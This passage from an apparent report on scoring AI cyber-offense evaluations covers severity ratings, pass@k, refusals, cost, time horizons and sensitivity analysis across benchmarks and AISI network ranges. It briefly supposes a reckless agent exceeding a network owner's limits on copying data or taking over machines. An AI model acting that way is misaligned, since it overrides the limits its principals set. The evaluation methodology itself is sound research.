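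Since the changes went up and down about equally often, they should partly cancel out over a long list. Suppose an agent has 25 medium findings, worth 3 points each, and each has a one-in-five chance of being changed to high (5 points) and the same chance of being changed to low (2 points). The expected total rises from 75 to 80, because an upward error adds 2 points while a downward one subtracts only 1. The standard deviation of the total is about 5, so if raters assess two such agents independently, one could easily lead by 5 points because of rating errors alone.

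Organizations that publish severity ratings also disagree with each other. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's ratings with those of the organizations that issue CVE entries, using data up to January 2025. Among about 44,000 entries that both had rated, the scores differed in 61%. This figure overstates the overall disagreement, because the NVD may leave an issuer's rating in place when it agrees. If every rating the NVD left in place counts as agreement, the share falls to about 37%.

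The share of issuers whose median entry differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight metrics fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% between February 2025 and March 2026. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to better descriptions. Both percentages treat an entry as agreeing if the NVD did not rate it, so some of the drop could have come from the NVD rating fewer entries.

### Severity and risk

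The base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all the places where people use the software. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or what the affected machine is worth to its owner. Manion estimated that of about 20,000 new vulnerabilities a year, attackers used perhaps hundreds or fewer. The designers expected users to adjust the score to their own circumstances, which usually lowers it, but many people use only the base score.

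The maintainers defend CVSS by calling this misuse. Bruce Monroe of Intel, a member of their group, replied to the Carnegie Mellon paper on the mailing list that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that government bodies using it alone have a problem with education rather than with CVSS. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco similarly told CyberScoop that most complaints come from using CVSS as a complete solution.

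The sum of CVSS base scores is a poor measure of danger because the formula gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight. A network attack that needs no account or user interaction scores 7.5 whether it only exposes all of a water pump's data or only stops the pump, though the operator would rather have the data exposed. When an evaluation concerns one network, the evaluator can rate each finding by its effect there. Base scores are more appropriate for flaws in software that thousands of organizations use in different ways.

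CERT/CC's *Representing Information* describes Carnegie Mellon's own alternative, a system that recommends decisions from qualitative information without unjustified conversion to numbers. This suits a company deciding which flaws to repair this week, but it doesn't produce a total for comparing two agents. Anyone who wants a total has to decide how many small findings equal a large one.

### Sums, points and money

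Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gotta Catch 'em All* that CVSS has no official rule for combining the scores of several vulnerabilities. They warn that if the scores are added, many minor flaws can inflate the total, and if only the highest score is used, a single critical flaw determines the result even if nobody can exploit it. Their method starts by combining the scores s₁, s₂… into a value that approaches 10 but never exceeds it: 10 × [1 − (1 − s₁/10)(1 − s₂/10)…]. It then corrects for factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

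Suppose one agent reports a single vulnerability rated 9.8 and another reports two rated 5.0. The point scale from the report's first example assigns 8 points to a critical finding, 5 to high, 3 to medium, 2 to low and 1 to informational.

| Rule | One finding at 9.8 | Two findings at 5.0 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 1 | 2 | Two findings |
| Sum of CVSS scores | 9.8 | 10.0 | Two findings |
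| Points by label | 8 | 6 | One finding |
| Highest score | 9.8 | 5.0 | One finding |
| Combination capped at 10, without corrections | 9.8 | 7.5 | One finding |

The two medium findings' CVSS scores add up to only 0.2 more than the critical finding's, so rating one of them 4.7 instead of 5.0 reverses the result. That change does not affect the result on the point scale, but moving a finding across a severity boundary can. If the critical finding were rated 8.9, it would count as high and earn 5 points, less than the two medium findings' 6.

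Whether a critical finding outweighs two medium ones depends on the scale. The point scale makes a critical finding worth 2.7 times as much as a medium one, while the CVSS scores in this example make it worth 1.96 times as much. Evaluators can ask experts directly. *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2022) derives scores from pairwise comparisons, and experts could compare one critical flaw with two medium ones in the same way.

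On the point scale, five low findings still score higher than one critical finding, as in the first example. A scale of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 would prevent this, but then a single disputed label could decide the comparison. Evaluators could instead give no weight to vulnerabilities below a chosen severity. Conde and colleagues allow this by letting evaluators leave those vulnerabilities off the ground-truth list.

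BountyBench uses bug bounties, the rewards paid for reporting flaws, as weights. Agents have to detect, exploit or patch 40 vulnerabilities for which researchers earned between $10 and $30,485. An agent's success rate counts every task equally, but its dollar total weights each task by the bounty, so the largest bounty counts as much as about 3,000 of the smallest. In a hypothetical example, one agent completes ten of the 40 tasks, each worth $200, and another completes two, worth $5,000 and $300. The first agent has the higher success rate (25% versus 5%), but the second has the higher dollar total ($5,300 versus $2,000) because of its single $5,000 task.

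Unlike severity scores, dollar amounts can be added, since two $500 bounties pay $1,000. But the size of a bounty reflects the company's budget as well as the harm a flaw could cause. A flaw in a free library that millions of programs use may earn less than a similar flaw in one rich company's website. Companies also often set bounties by severity label, so raters' disagreements about severity can affect the amounts. A dollar total is a good measure of how much an agent could earn from bounties, but using it to judge danger means relying on another debatable set of weights.

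### A comparison that needs no particular weights

Sometimes the choice of weights cannot reverse the ranking of two agents. An evaluator can check this by counting each agent's findings at or above every severity level, starting with the critical ones, then the critical and high ones together, and so on down. If one agent has at least as many as the other in every count, it scores at least as high under any weights that are never negative and never decrease with severity. If it has fewer in any count, some such weights favor the other agent.

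The proof is short. Number the levels from 1 (lowest) to m (highest), with weights 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₘ, and set w₀ = 0. Let J(i) and K(i) be the numbers of findings that agents J and K have at level i or above. A finding's weight is the sum of the steps from 0 up to its own level, so every finding at level i or above earns the step wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁ exactly once. The difference between the agents' scores is therefore

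score of J − score of K = the sum over all levels i of (wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁) × [J(i) − K(i)].

Let J(i) and K(i) be the number of findings J and K have at severity level i or above, and suppose the weights are non-negative and never fall as severity rises. A score is then the sum, over all levels, of the count at or above each level times the increase in weight from the level below. If J(i) is at least K(i) at every level, J therefore scores at least as high as K under any such weights. If K has more findings at or above some level i, some weights put K ahead. For example, if findings below that level get a weight of 0 and all others get 1, the scores are J(i) and K(i), so K scores higher. K still scores higher if the zeros are replaced with very small positive weights that rise slightly with severity.

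Suppose J has 2 critical findings, 1 high, 3 medium and 1 low, while K has 3 high, 2 medium and 2 low.

| Findings at or above this level | J | K | K with two more low findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 7 | 7 | 9 |

K has more high and more low findings than J, but J is never behind in the cumulative counts, so no reasonable weights put K ahead. If K had two more low findings, it would lead in the last row, and the result would depend on the weights. J would still win by 32 to 29 with weights of 8, 5, 3 and 2, but K would win by 26 to 25 with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2. An evaluator who says J is better would then have to justify the steeper scale.

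In the report's first example, agent B had three critical findings, and agent C had two critical and two medium ones. B had more critical findings and C had more findings rated medium or above, so neither passed the test against the other. Before any penalty for invalid findings, B won by 24 points to 22. If the points had been CVSS scores, with 9.8 for each critical finding and 5.0 for each medium one, C would have won by 29.6 to 29.4.

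The test also covers rules that don't add up weights, such as taking the highest score or the combination capped at 10, because each of K's original findings can be paired with a different finding of J's that is at least as severe. It doesn't cover average severity, which falls when an agent adds a minor finding to a list of serious ones. Penalties for invalid findings need a separate check, but J stays ahead under any fixed deduction if it also has no more invalid findings than K.

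Evaluators can allow for disputed ratings by giving the leading agent's findings the lowest defensible label and its rival's findings the highest. Suppose one of J's critical findings might be high, and one of the original K's high findings might be critical. The counts then become 1, 3, 6 and 7 for J and 1, 3, 5 and 7 for K, so J still passes.

### Who rates the findings, and on what evidence

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rated a flaw in it low severity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the same flaw 9.1, which is critical. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes asking the agency to lower the score at least to 5.3. On the point scale, the flaw is worth 2 points under the developers' rating, 3 under the score Stenberg requested and 8 under CISA's. A single disagreement like this can decide a comparison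 between agents.

Developers who rate bugs in their own software, as Mozilla does for Firefox, know the code best, but they may want to keep ratings low to protect the product's reputation. Manion thought vendors' complaints about high scores were probably partly honest correction and partly self-interest. But a vendor that wants customers to install a patch quickly has a reason not to rate the flaw too low.

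Zhang and colleagues report that, where severity scores conflict, software vendors rate vulnerabilities 1.2 points higher than the NVD and security researchers rate them 1.1 points lower. Their regression has a constant of −1.5, however, so these figures seem to be differences from other issuers rather than from the NVD. If so, vendors rate slightly below the NVD and researchers about 2.6 points below it. An evaluator who took one agent's severities from a vendor and another's from the NVD would then favor the second agent.

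Agents shouldn't rate their own findings for the official score, because they could raise it by exaggerating the impact. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people who submit reports to bug bounty platforms also exaggerate in the hope of a reward.

Raters should also not know who wrote a report. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score. A rater who expects AI reports to be trivial, or whose employer sells the agent, could also work backwards from the score they want. The risk is greatest in contests between agents and people, such as the ARTEMIS study. To hide the author, evaluators can put all reports into the same template, mix them, and give each one to two raters. Only removing names may not be enough, since the writing style can show that a language model wrote a report.

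The rater must also decide whether to score the impact an agent demonstrated or the impact the flaw might allow. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst case when a description lacks key information. Under that practice, a vague report can score higher than a careful one. Suppose an agent uses the banking site's login flaw to read one unimportant value. A rater who scores only that evidence gives the finding 5.3, or 3 points, while a rater who assumes the flaw gives full control of the system scores it 9.8, or 8 points.

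Carrying out an attack can also reveal obstacles that a description leaves out. Two analysts who had exploited a flaw in runC, a program that runs software containers, said the attacker first needed administrator rights inside the container. The NVD, Red Hat and the Ubuntu developer Canonical had all rated the flaw as requiring no privileges. The difference hardly matters in this case, because the published ratings work out at 7.5 to 8.6 and the analysts' at 7.7, which are all high severity.

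The most useful record gives each finding two severities, one for the demonstrated impact and one for the plausible worst case. Demonstrated impact is better for comparing what agents can do, provided they were all allowed to go equally far. The owner of a live network may forbid testers to copy data or take over a machine, and a skilled agent that obeys will then demonstrate less than a reckless one that doesn't. The worst case is better for an owner deciding what to repair, since the next intruder won't stop where the test did.

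## Combining tasks and repeated attempts

Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. They must then choose how to combine the attempts at each task and how to combine the tasks into one score. Either choice can change which agent ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the result of every run.

### Four ways to combine attempts

Mean success is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The chance that all k succeed is sometimes written pass^k. When agents produce lists of findings, the evaluator can also take the union, which is every distinct finding from all the runs.

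Suppose an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded. To estimate pass@k, imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. The draw contains no success with probability C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. It requires at least k attempts. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which uses the observed success rate c/n, gives results that are too low on average. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, while the simpler formula gives 83%. The unbiased estimate for success on all k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

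The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent L always solves the same 10 of 20 tasks and never the others, while agent M has a 30% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 50% | 30% |
| Pass@2 | 50% | 51% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 97% |
| Success on both of two attempts | 50% | 9% |
| Success on all ten attempts | 50% | under 0.001% |

M overtakes L with two attempts per task. With ten, M solves 19.4 of the 20 tasks on average, because its chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Putting L's overall success rate of 50% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give a pass@10 of 99.9%, even though L never solves more than half of the tasks.

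Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry, if failures have little consequence and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of alerting defenders, who then end the attack. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). For M, with p = 0.3, this probability is 68% when d is 20%. It falls to 50%, the same as L's score, when d reaches 43%.

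To be called reliable, an agent must succeed on every attempt. A company that wants to run the same check every night should choose L if that check is one of L's ten tasks, because M would succeed two nights in a row only 9% of the time.

Ten attempts are often too few to show that a task is beyond a model. An agent with a 3% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about 74% of the time, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

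If each vulnerability counts as a task, the expected number of distinct vulnerabilities in the union of findings from k runs is the sum of their pass@k values. This explains how Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall when Conde and colleagues pooled three runs. They recommend publishing the pooled score next to the mean and standard deviation of single runs, and suggest testing agents both with and without memory of earlier runs. Three runs cost three times as much as one, so a fair comparison would triple the budget of a rival that runs only once.

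### Which tasks count, and how much

A plain average over tasks gives the most weight to the difficulty tier with the most tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. The expert tasks make up 11% of the score if every task counts equally, and 25% if every tier does. Suppose agents W and X take these tasks, and each agent's success rate is the same across the three lower tiers.

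| Agent | Lower tiers | Expert tier | Average over tasks | Average over tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100% | 30% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| X | 95% | 60% | 91.0% | 86.3% |

W has the highest average if all tasks count equally, but X does if all tiers count equally. The average over tiers is probably a better measure of danger here, because W's lead in the task average comes from tasks that a person with modest training could do.

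Evaluators also drop tasks. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its full suite so that it could compare new results with old ones. When it repeated its comparison of open and closed models with all 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models, so the dropped tasks don't explain the result.

The type of task made more difference. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI concludes that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The short-task results support a narrowing gap, but a lag of almost seven months on the range is also consistent with the earlier estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, scoring below a model seven months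 older that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

Tasks that every agent solves can't change how agents rank on an unweighted average, but they make the differences between agents look smaller. An agent that solves 4 of 10 hard tasks scores twice as high as one that solves 2. If the test also includes 90 easy tasks that both solve, their scores become 94% and 92%. According to The Decoder, all current frontier models have fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

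A perfect score can also depend more on the tasks than on the model's ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Averages over different skills can hide a weakness. In Irregular's tests of single tasks, Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%, but on evading detection Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An attacker on a monitored network would gain less from Astra's improvement than the average suggests.

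The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combines benchmark results using a method inspired by item response theory, which test designers use to score exams. Such methods estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can receive comparable scores without attempting the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

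The method works best if one general ability explains most of the results. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI's estimate used only ExploitBench's 41 tasks and had a wider confidence interval than the estimates for the other models. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but probably not for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually weak at writing exploits and better at other kinds of hacking.

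### One Cybench, several scores

Scores on Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, depend heavily on how the benchmark is run. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three runs on 39 challenges and averaged the results. A run could submit up to three flags and usually ended if it cost more than $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76% under this protocol. Mayoral-Vilches allowed a single short attempt at each subtask, and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 29%. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had become much worse at hacking.

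Allowing three submissions within one attempt helps an agent less than allowing three separate attempts. The agent can correct itself after submitting a decoy or mistyping the flag, but it can't start over with a new approach. Scoring three attempts as pass@3 would help inconsistent agents the most, while averaging them, as Kassianik and colleagues did, gives no credit for retrying.

Refusals had a larger effect than any of these limits. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the other 11. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so it scored 9.4%. They also tested two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. The third column below excludes refused runs, and the last column gives results from new runs after OpenAI verified the evaluators' account.

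| Model | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 79.5% | 87% | 72.6% |
| Terra | 65.8% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Sol | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |

Excluding refusals reverses the order of the three models, and the later runs produced the same order. Eleven runs alone are weak evidence about Sol, and Kassianik and colleagues warn that something besides the account's status may have changed between the two sets of runs. Still, the original scores mostly measured how often each model refused. GPT-5.5, which had the study's highest score, 94%, also solved every run it didn't refuse, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models.

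### What cost changes

Kassianik and colleagues also asked how much the ranking depends on spending. They replayed the logs of four models and counted a run as failed once it had cost more than $0.80.

| Model | Full budget | Capped at $0.80 | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 91.5% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 76.1% | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 55.6% | $3.18 |
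| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | $3.78 |

The cap lowers Opus 4.8's result the most, but the order of the models stays the same. DeepSeek v4 Pro loses nothing because its original runs already had a cap of $0.75. Ranking the models by cost per solve also gives the same order, though the figure for Opus comes from a separate run. The published costs seem to be the spending on all three runs divided by the average number of solves in one run, so GPT-5.5 probably cost about $0.39 per successful attempt. This calculation would inflate every model's cost by the same factor.

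However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve of any model in the study, at $0.42, in the runs where it solved 9.4% of tasks. Refusing costs almost nothing, so a model that declines nearly every task can look very efficient. Success within a fixed budget is a better measure because it counts the unsolved tasks.

Low prices matter more when an attacker can retry. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt costs as much as 44 DeepSeek attempts. If the same ratio held for harder tasks, an attacker could spend the price of one Opus attempt on DeepSeek and have a 90% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves only 5% of the time. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that the cheaper model can't solve at all.

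### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview seemed to rank in opposite orders on two of AISI's tests. On the expert tier of the short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 2.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the expert scores as average pass rates and also lists 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four percentages fit 105 attempts per model, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If that total is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 points in favor of Mythos Preview to 15 in favor of GPT-5.5. On the range, the two models differ by a single run, which could easily happen by chance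 if they were equally good.

Neither test shows which model is better, so the results are not a real reversal. AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 on the range, which would tie it with the original version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is much more likely to be real.

### Time horizons

AISI combines results from tasks of different lengths into a time horizon, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. It works out how a model's success rate changes with task length and reports the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

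The required success rate can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose agent Y has a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks, and agent Z has the same chance on three-hour tasks. Suppose also that each doubling of task length divides Y's odds of success by 2.7 and Z's by 7.4. Y then has the longer horizon at 50% reliability, but Z ranks first at 80%, with a horizon of 111 minutes to Y's 92.

AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months depends on several other choices. Without the limit on tokens per task, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. At the long end of the scale, AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. The choice of models matters less. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means horizons grow 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold per year.

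Errors in the human times change the doubling time only if they vary with task length. If every task really takes half as long as AISI assumes, all the horizons halve and the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the short tasks have accurate times while the "eight-hour" tasks take four hours. Growth from 15 minutes to eight hours is five doublings, or 23.5 months at AISI's rate. The true growth would be four doublings in the same period, or one every 5.9 months.

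These estimates don't include Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did better than the trend predicted. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite can't measure the full length of its horizon. Software-task data from METR, an evaluation group, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes rapid growth more credible than it would be from AISI's suite alone.

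### Percentiles against human teams

Ranking AI against human CTF teams avoids the problem of choosing human times, but evaluators still have to choose which human teams to compare against. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, invited AI teams to two competitions, one with about 400 teams and one with about 8,000. The AI teams reached the top 5% at the smaller event and the top 10% at the larger one. This doesn't mean that they did better at the smaller event, because the opponents and challenges were different.

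The percentile can also change within one event, depending on which teams are counted. Finishing 800th among 8,000 teams is in the top 10%. If half of the registered teams never solved anything and the evaluator leaves them out, the same finish is only in the top 20%. Among the best 1,000 teams, it is in the bottom quarter. An evaluator can use the whole field to support a claim that AI beats typical entrants, but needs a comparison group of professionals to support a claim about professionals.

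### From scores to decisions

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate harm. It presents nine models, each covering a different kind of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these quantities at given scores on Cybench and BountyBench, and the researchers used language models to make such estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine models, the AI capabilities of the time increased the expected harm.

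Because the risk model already counts the number of attempts separately, mean success is a better estimate of the chance of success than pass@10, which would count at least some of the retries twice. The estimate also depends on the test protocol, since GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score could be either 9% or 87%. The model multiplies four quantities, so overestimating each by 20% roughly doubles the expected harm (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say that the experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. At this stage, such models are more useful for finding where experts disagree than for setting a limit on acceptable risk.

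AI developers' thresholds use scores less directly. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, so a low average score doesn't rule out that a model meets it. A model that carries out a new attack on a hardened target once in ten attempts can still do it, and an attacker may be able to pay for ten attempts. Pass@k therefore fits the threshold's wording better than mean success does. Repeated success on one target doesn't satisfy the part of the definition that requires exploits in "many" critical systems, so evaluators also need to count the different targets a model can exploit. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers must weigh their models' benefits to defenders, and attack success rates don't measure those benefits.

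### Zero Energy, where most rules agree

AISI's December 2026 results on the Zero Energy range are much less sensitive to the scoring rule. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so both score 100% on mean success, pass@k and success on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores zero. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's mean to 92%, still far above Sol's.

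Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the article's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median is a better guide to the time and cost of one attempt.

Twelve successes don't prove near-perfect reliability, because they are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. A model with that rate would succeed ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. All the runs also used the same network, so they provide little evidence of how often the models would succeed on others.

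The test conditions limit the conclusion further. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team of defenders watching and responding. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without login credentials.

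AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, particularly the criterion of devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target. The setup error weakens this evidence for attacks that start from outside, regardless of the aggregation rule. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and from an existing foothold separately. Thesis9 also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its zero applies only to the budget and setup AISI used.

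## Testing whether a conclusion survives other scoring rules

Each agent's score depends on several scoring decisions that another evaluator could reasonably have made differently. A sensitivity analysis tests how much a conclusion changes when those decisions change. It usually takes little extra work, because the evaluator can apply new rules to the stored results (rescoring) without running the agents again.

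Researchers in other fields developed the methods for this kind of test. In psychology, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis for every reasonable way of preparing the data. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) plots all the results in order of size, marks the choices behind each one, and tests the whole set for statistical significance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers indexes that rank countries, which raise much the same problems as rankings of agents. AI researchers have begun to draw on this work. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varies the language-model judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark, cites the first two methods.

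### Stating the claim and listing the options

The evaluator starts by writing the conclusion as a claim that the scores could disprove. "Agent C is good at hacking" is too vague. The company in the first example, which had to read every report it received, could test the claim "C is a better choice for us than B." C had two critical and two medium findings, all valid, while B had three critical findings and five invalid ones. Stating the company's purpose helps, because a scoring rule that suits an attacker doesn't test this claim.

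Next, the evaluator lists the defensible options at each step, with a reason for each. Suppose reviewers disagree about whether one of B's five invalid reports describes a real flaw of medium severity.

| Decision | Option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed report | Invalid | Nobody has reproduced the flaw |
| | Valid, medium | The explanation is convincing |
| Points for critical, medium and low | 8, 3, 2 | Critical flaws are far more harmful |
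| | 5, 3, 2 | Medium flaws also lead to costly break-ins |
| | 8, 3, 0 | The company never repairs low-severity flaws |
| Penalty per invalid finding | 0 | Software can reject the bad reports |
| | 0.5 | Staff can reject them quickly |
| | 1 | Staff have to investigate them |

Simonsohn et al. accept an analysis option only if it is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant with another option. Steegen et al. reanalyzed another team's psychology study and, where possible, took alternatives from that team's own papers, which made the options hard to dismiss. Cyber evaluators can similarly take alternative scoring rules from published benchmarks.

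Raters can also supply the alternative scores to test. In *On the Sensitivity of Cyber Assessment Methodologies*, Rowe, Miniter and Norman (2019) ask experts to rate possible attacks from 1 to 5 and mark which ratings could be a point too high or too low. They then repeatedly draw random ratings within those limits and rerank the attacks. In their example, an attack with a calculated score of 1.6 could score anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Evaluators could treat uncertain severity labels the same way.

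### From single changes to all combinations

In the first example, C beat B 22 to 19 on a point scale of 8, 3 and 2, with a penalty of 1 and all five of B's doubtful reports counted as invalid. Changing one of these decisions at a time gives five alternatives. C still wins with the smaller penalty and with either of the other point scales, but B wins 24 to 22 without a penalty and 23 to 22 if the disputed report is counted as valid.

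Changing one choice at a time is easy to explain, but it can miss changes that offset each other. Accepting the disputed report puts B ahead, but C leads again, 16 to 14, if the company also uses the flatter 5, 3, 2 scale. The evaluator should therefore try all 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. The table shows C's lead over B in points, so a negative number means B wins.

| Disputed report | Points | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 |
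|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 8, 3, 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Invalid | 5, 3, 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Invalid | 8, 3, 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Valid | 8, 3, 2 | −5 | −3 | −1 |
| Valid | 5, 3, 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Valid | 8, 3, 0 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

C leads under eight of the 18 rules, B leads under nine, and they tie under one, so the claim is not robust. The ranking depends heavily on whether a single report counts as valid. C leads under seven of the nine rules that treat the report as invalid, but under only one of the nine that treat it as valid.

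The OECD's handbook describes a way to measure how much each decision affects the results. The evaluator averages the results under each of that decision's options, then divides the variance of these averages by the variance of all the results. Here the penalty accounts for 40% of the variation in C's lead, the disputed report for 36% and the point scale for 24%.

If the company establishes whether the disputed flaw is real, it can discard half of the rules. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse. They reanalyzed a study of whether fertility affects women's religious and political views. Some of the variation came from an ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer answer would have cut the combinations for the first of two data sets from 120 to 40. The published result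 on religiosity in that data set was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result.

Evaluators should drop combinations of scoring choices that make no sense. For example, deducting points for each invalid finding and also multiplying the score by the share of valid ones would penalize an agent twice for the same reports. If too many combinations remain (ten decisions with three options each would give 59,049), a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

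### Break-even values

The table covers only three penalties and two values for a critical finding. Break-even values cover everything in between. Let a critical finding be worth w points and a medium one 3, and let p be the penalty for an invalid finding. If the disputed report is invalid, B scores 3w − 5p and C scores 2w + 6, so C leads when

w < 6 + 5p.

If the report is valid, B scores 3w + 3 − 4p, and C leads when

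w < 3 + 4p.

With w = 8, the penalty must exceed 0.4 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Suppose the company equates one point with an hour of staff time and finds that each invalid report wastes two hours. Then p = 2, and C is the better choice whether or not the disputed report is valid. The company can accept the claim even though fewer than half of the 18 rules supported it, because all the penalties on the original list were too low.

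### Reporting the share of rules and the range of ranks

The evaluator should report the share of rules that support the claim, here 8 of 18 (44%), and the highest and lowest rank each agent reaches. The first example also included agent A, which reported ten low-severity findings, and agent D, which reported three critical, two medium and ten low, all valid. D ranks first under all 18 rules, while A, B and C each rank anywhere from second to fourth. The evaluator can say that D did best, as the dominance test would also show, but should not name a runner-up without defending a particular rule.

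The 44% depends on which rules the evaluator listed, so it is not the probability that C is better than B. Neither B nor C has any low findings, so each agent's score is the same on the 8, 3, 2 scale as on the 8, 3, 0 scale. If the evaluator drops one of these scales as redundant, C leads under six of 12 rules, or 50%, and B under five. The evaluator could instead keep the original 18 rules and add the first example's other measure, points per report read. This adds only six rules, because combining the measure with a separate penalty would penalize invalid reports twice. C leads under all six, which raises its share to 14 of 24, or 58%.

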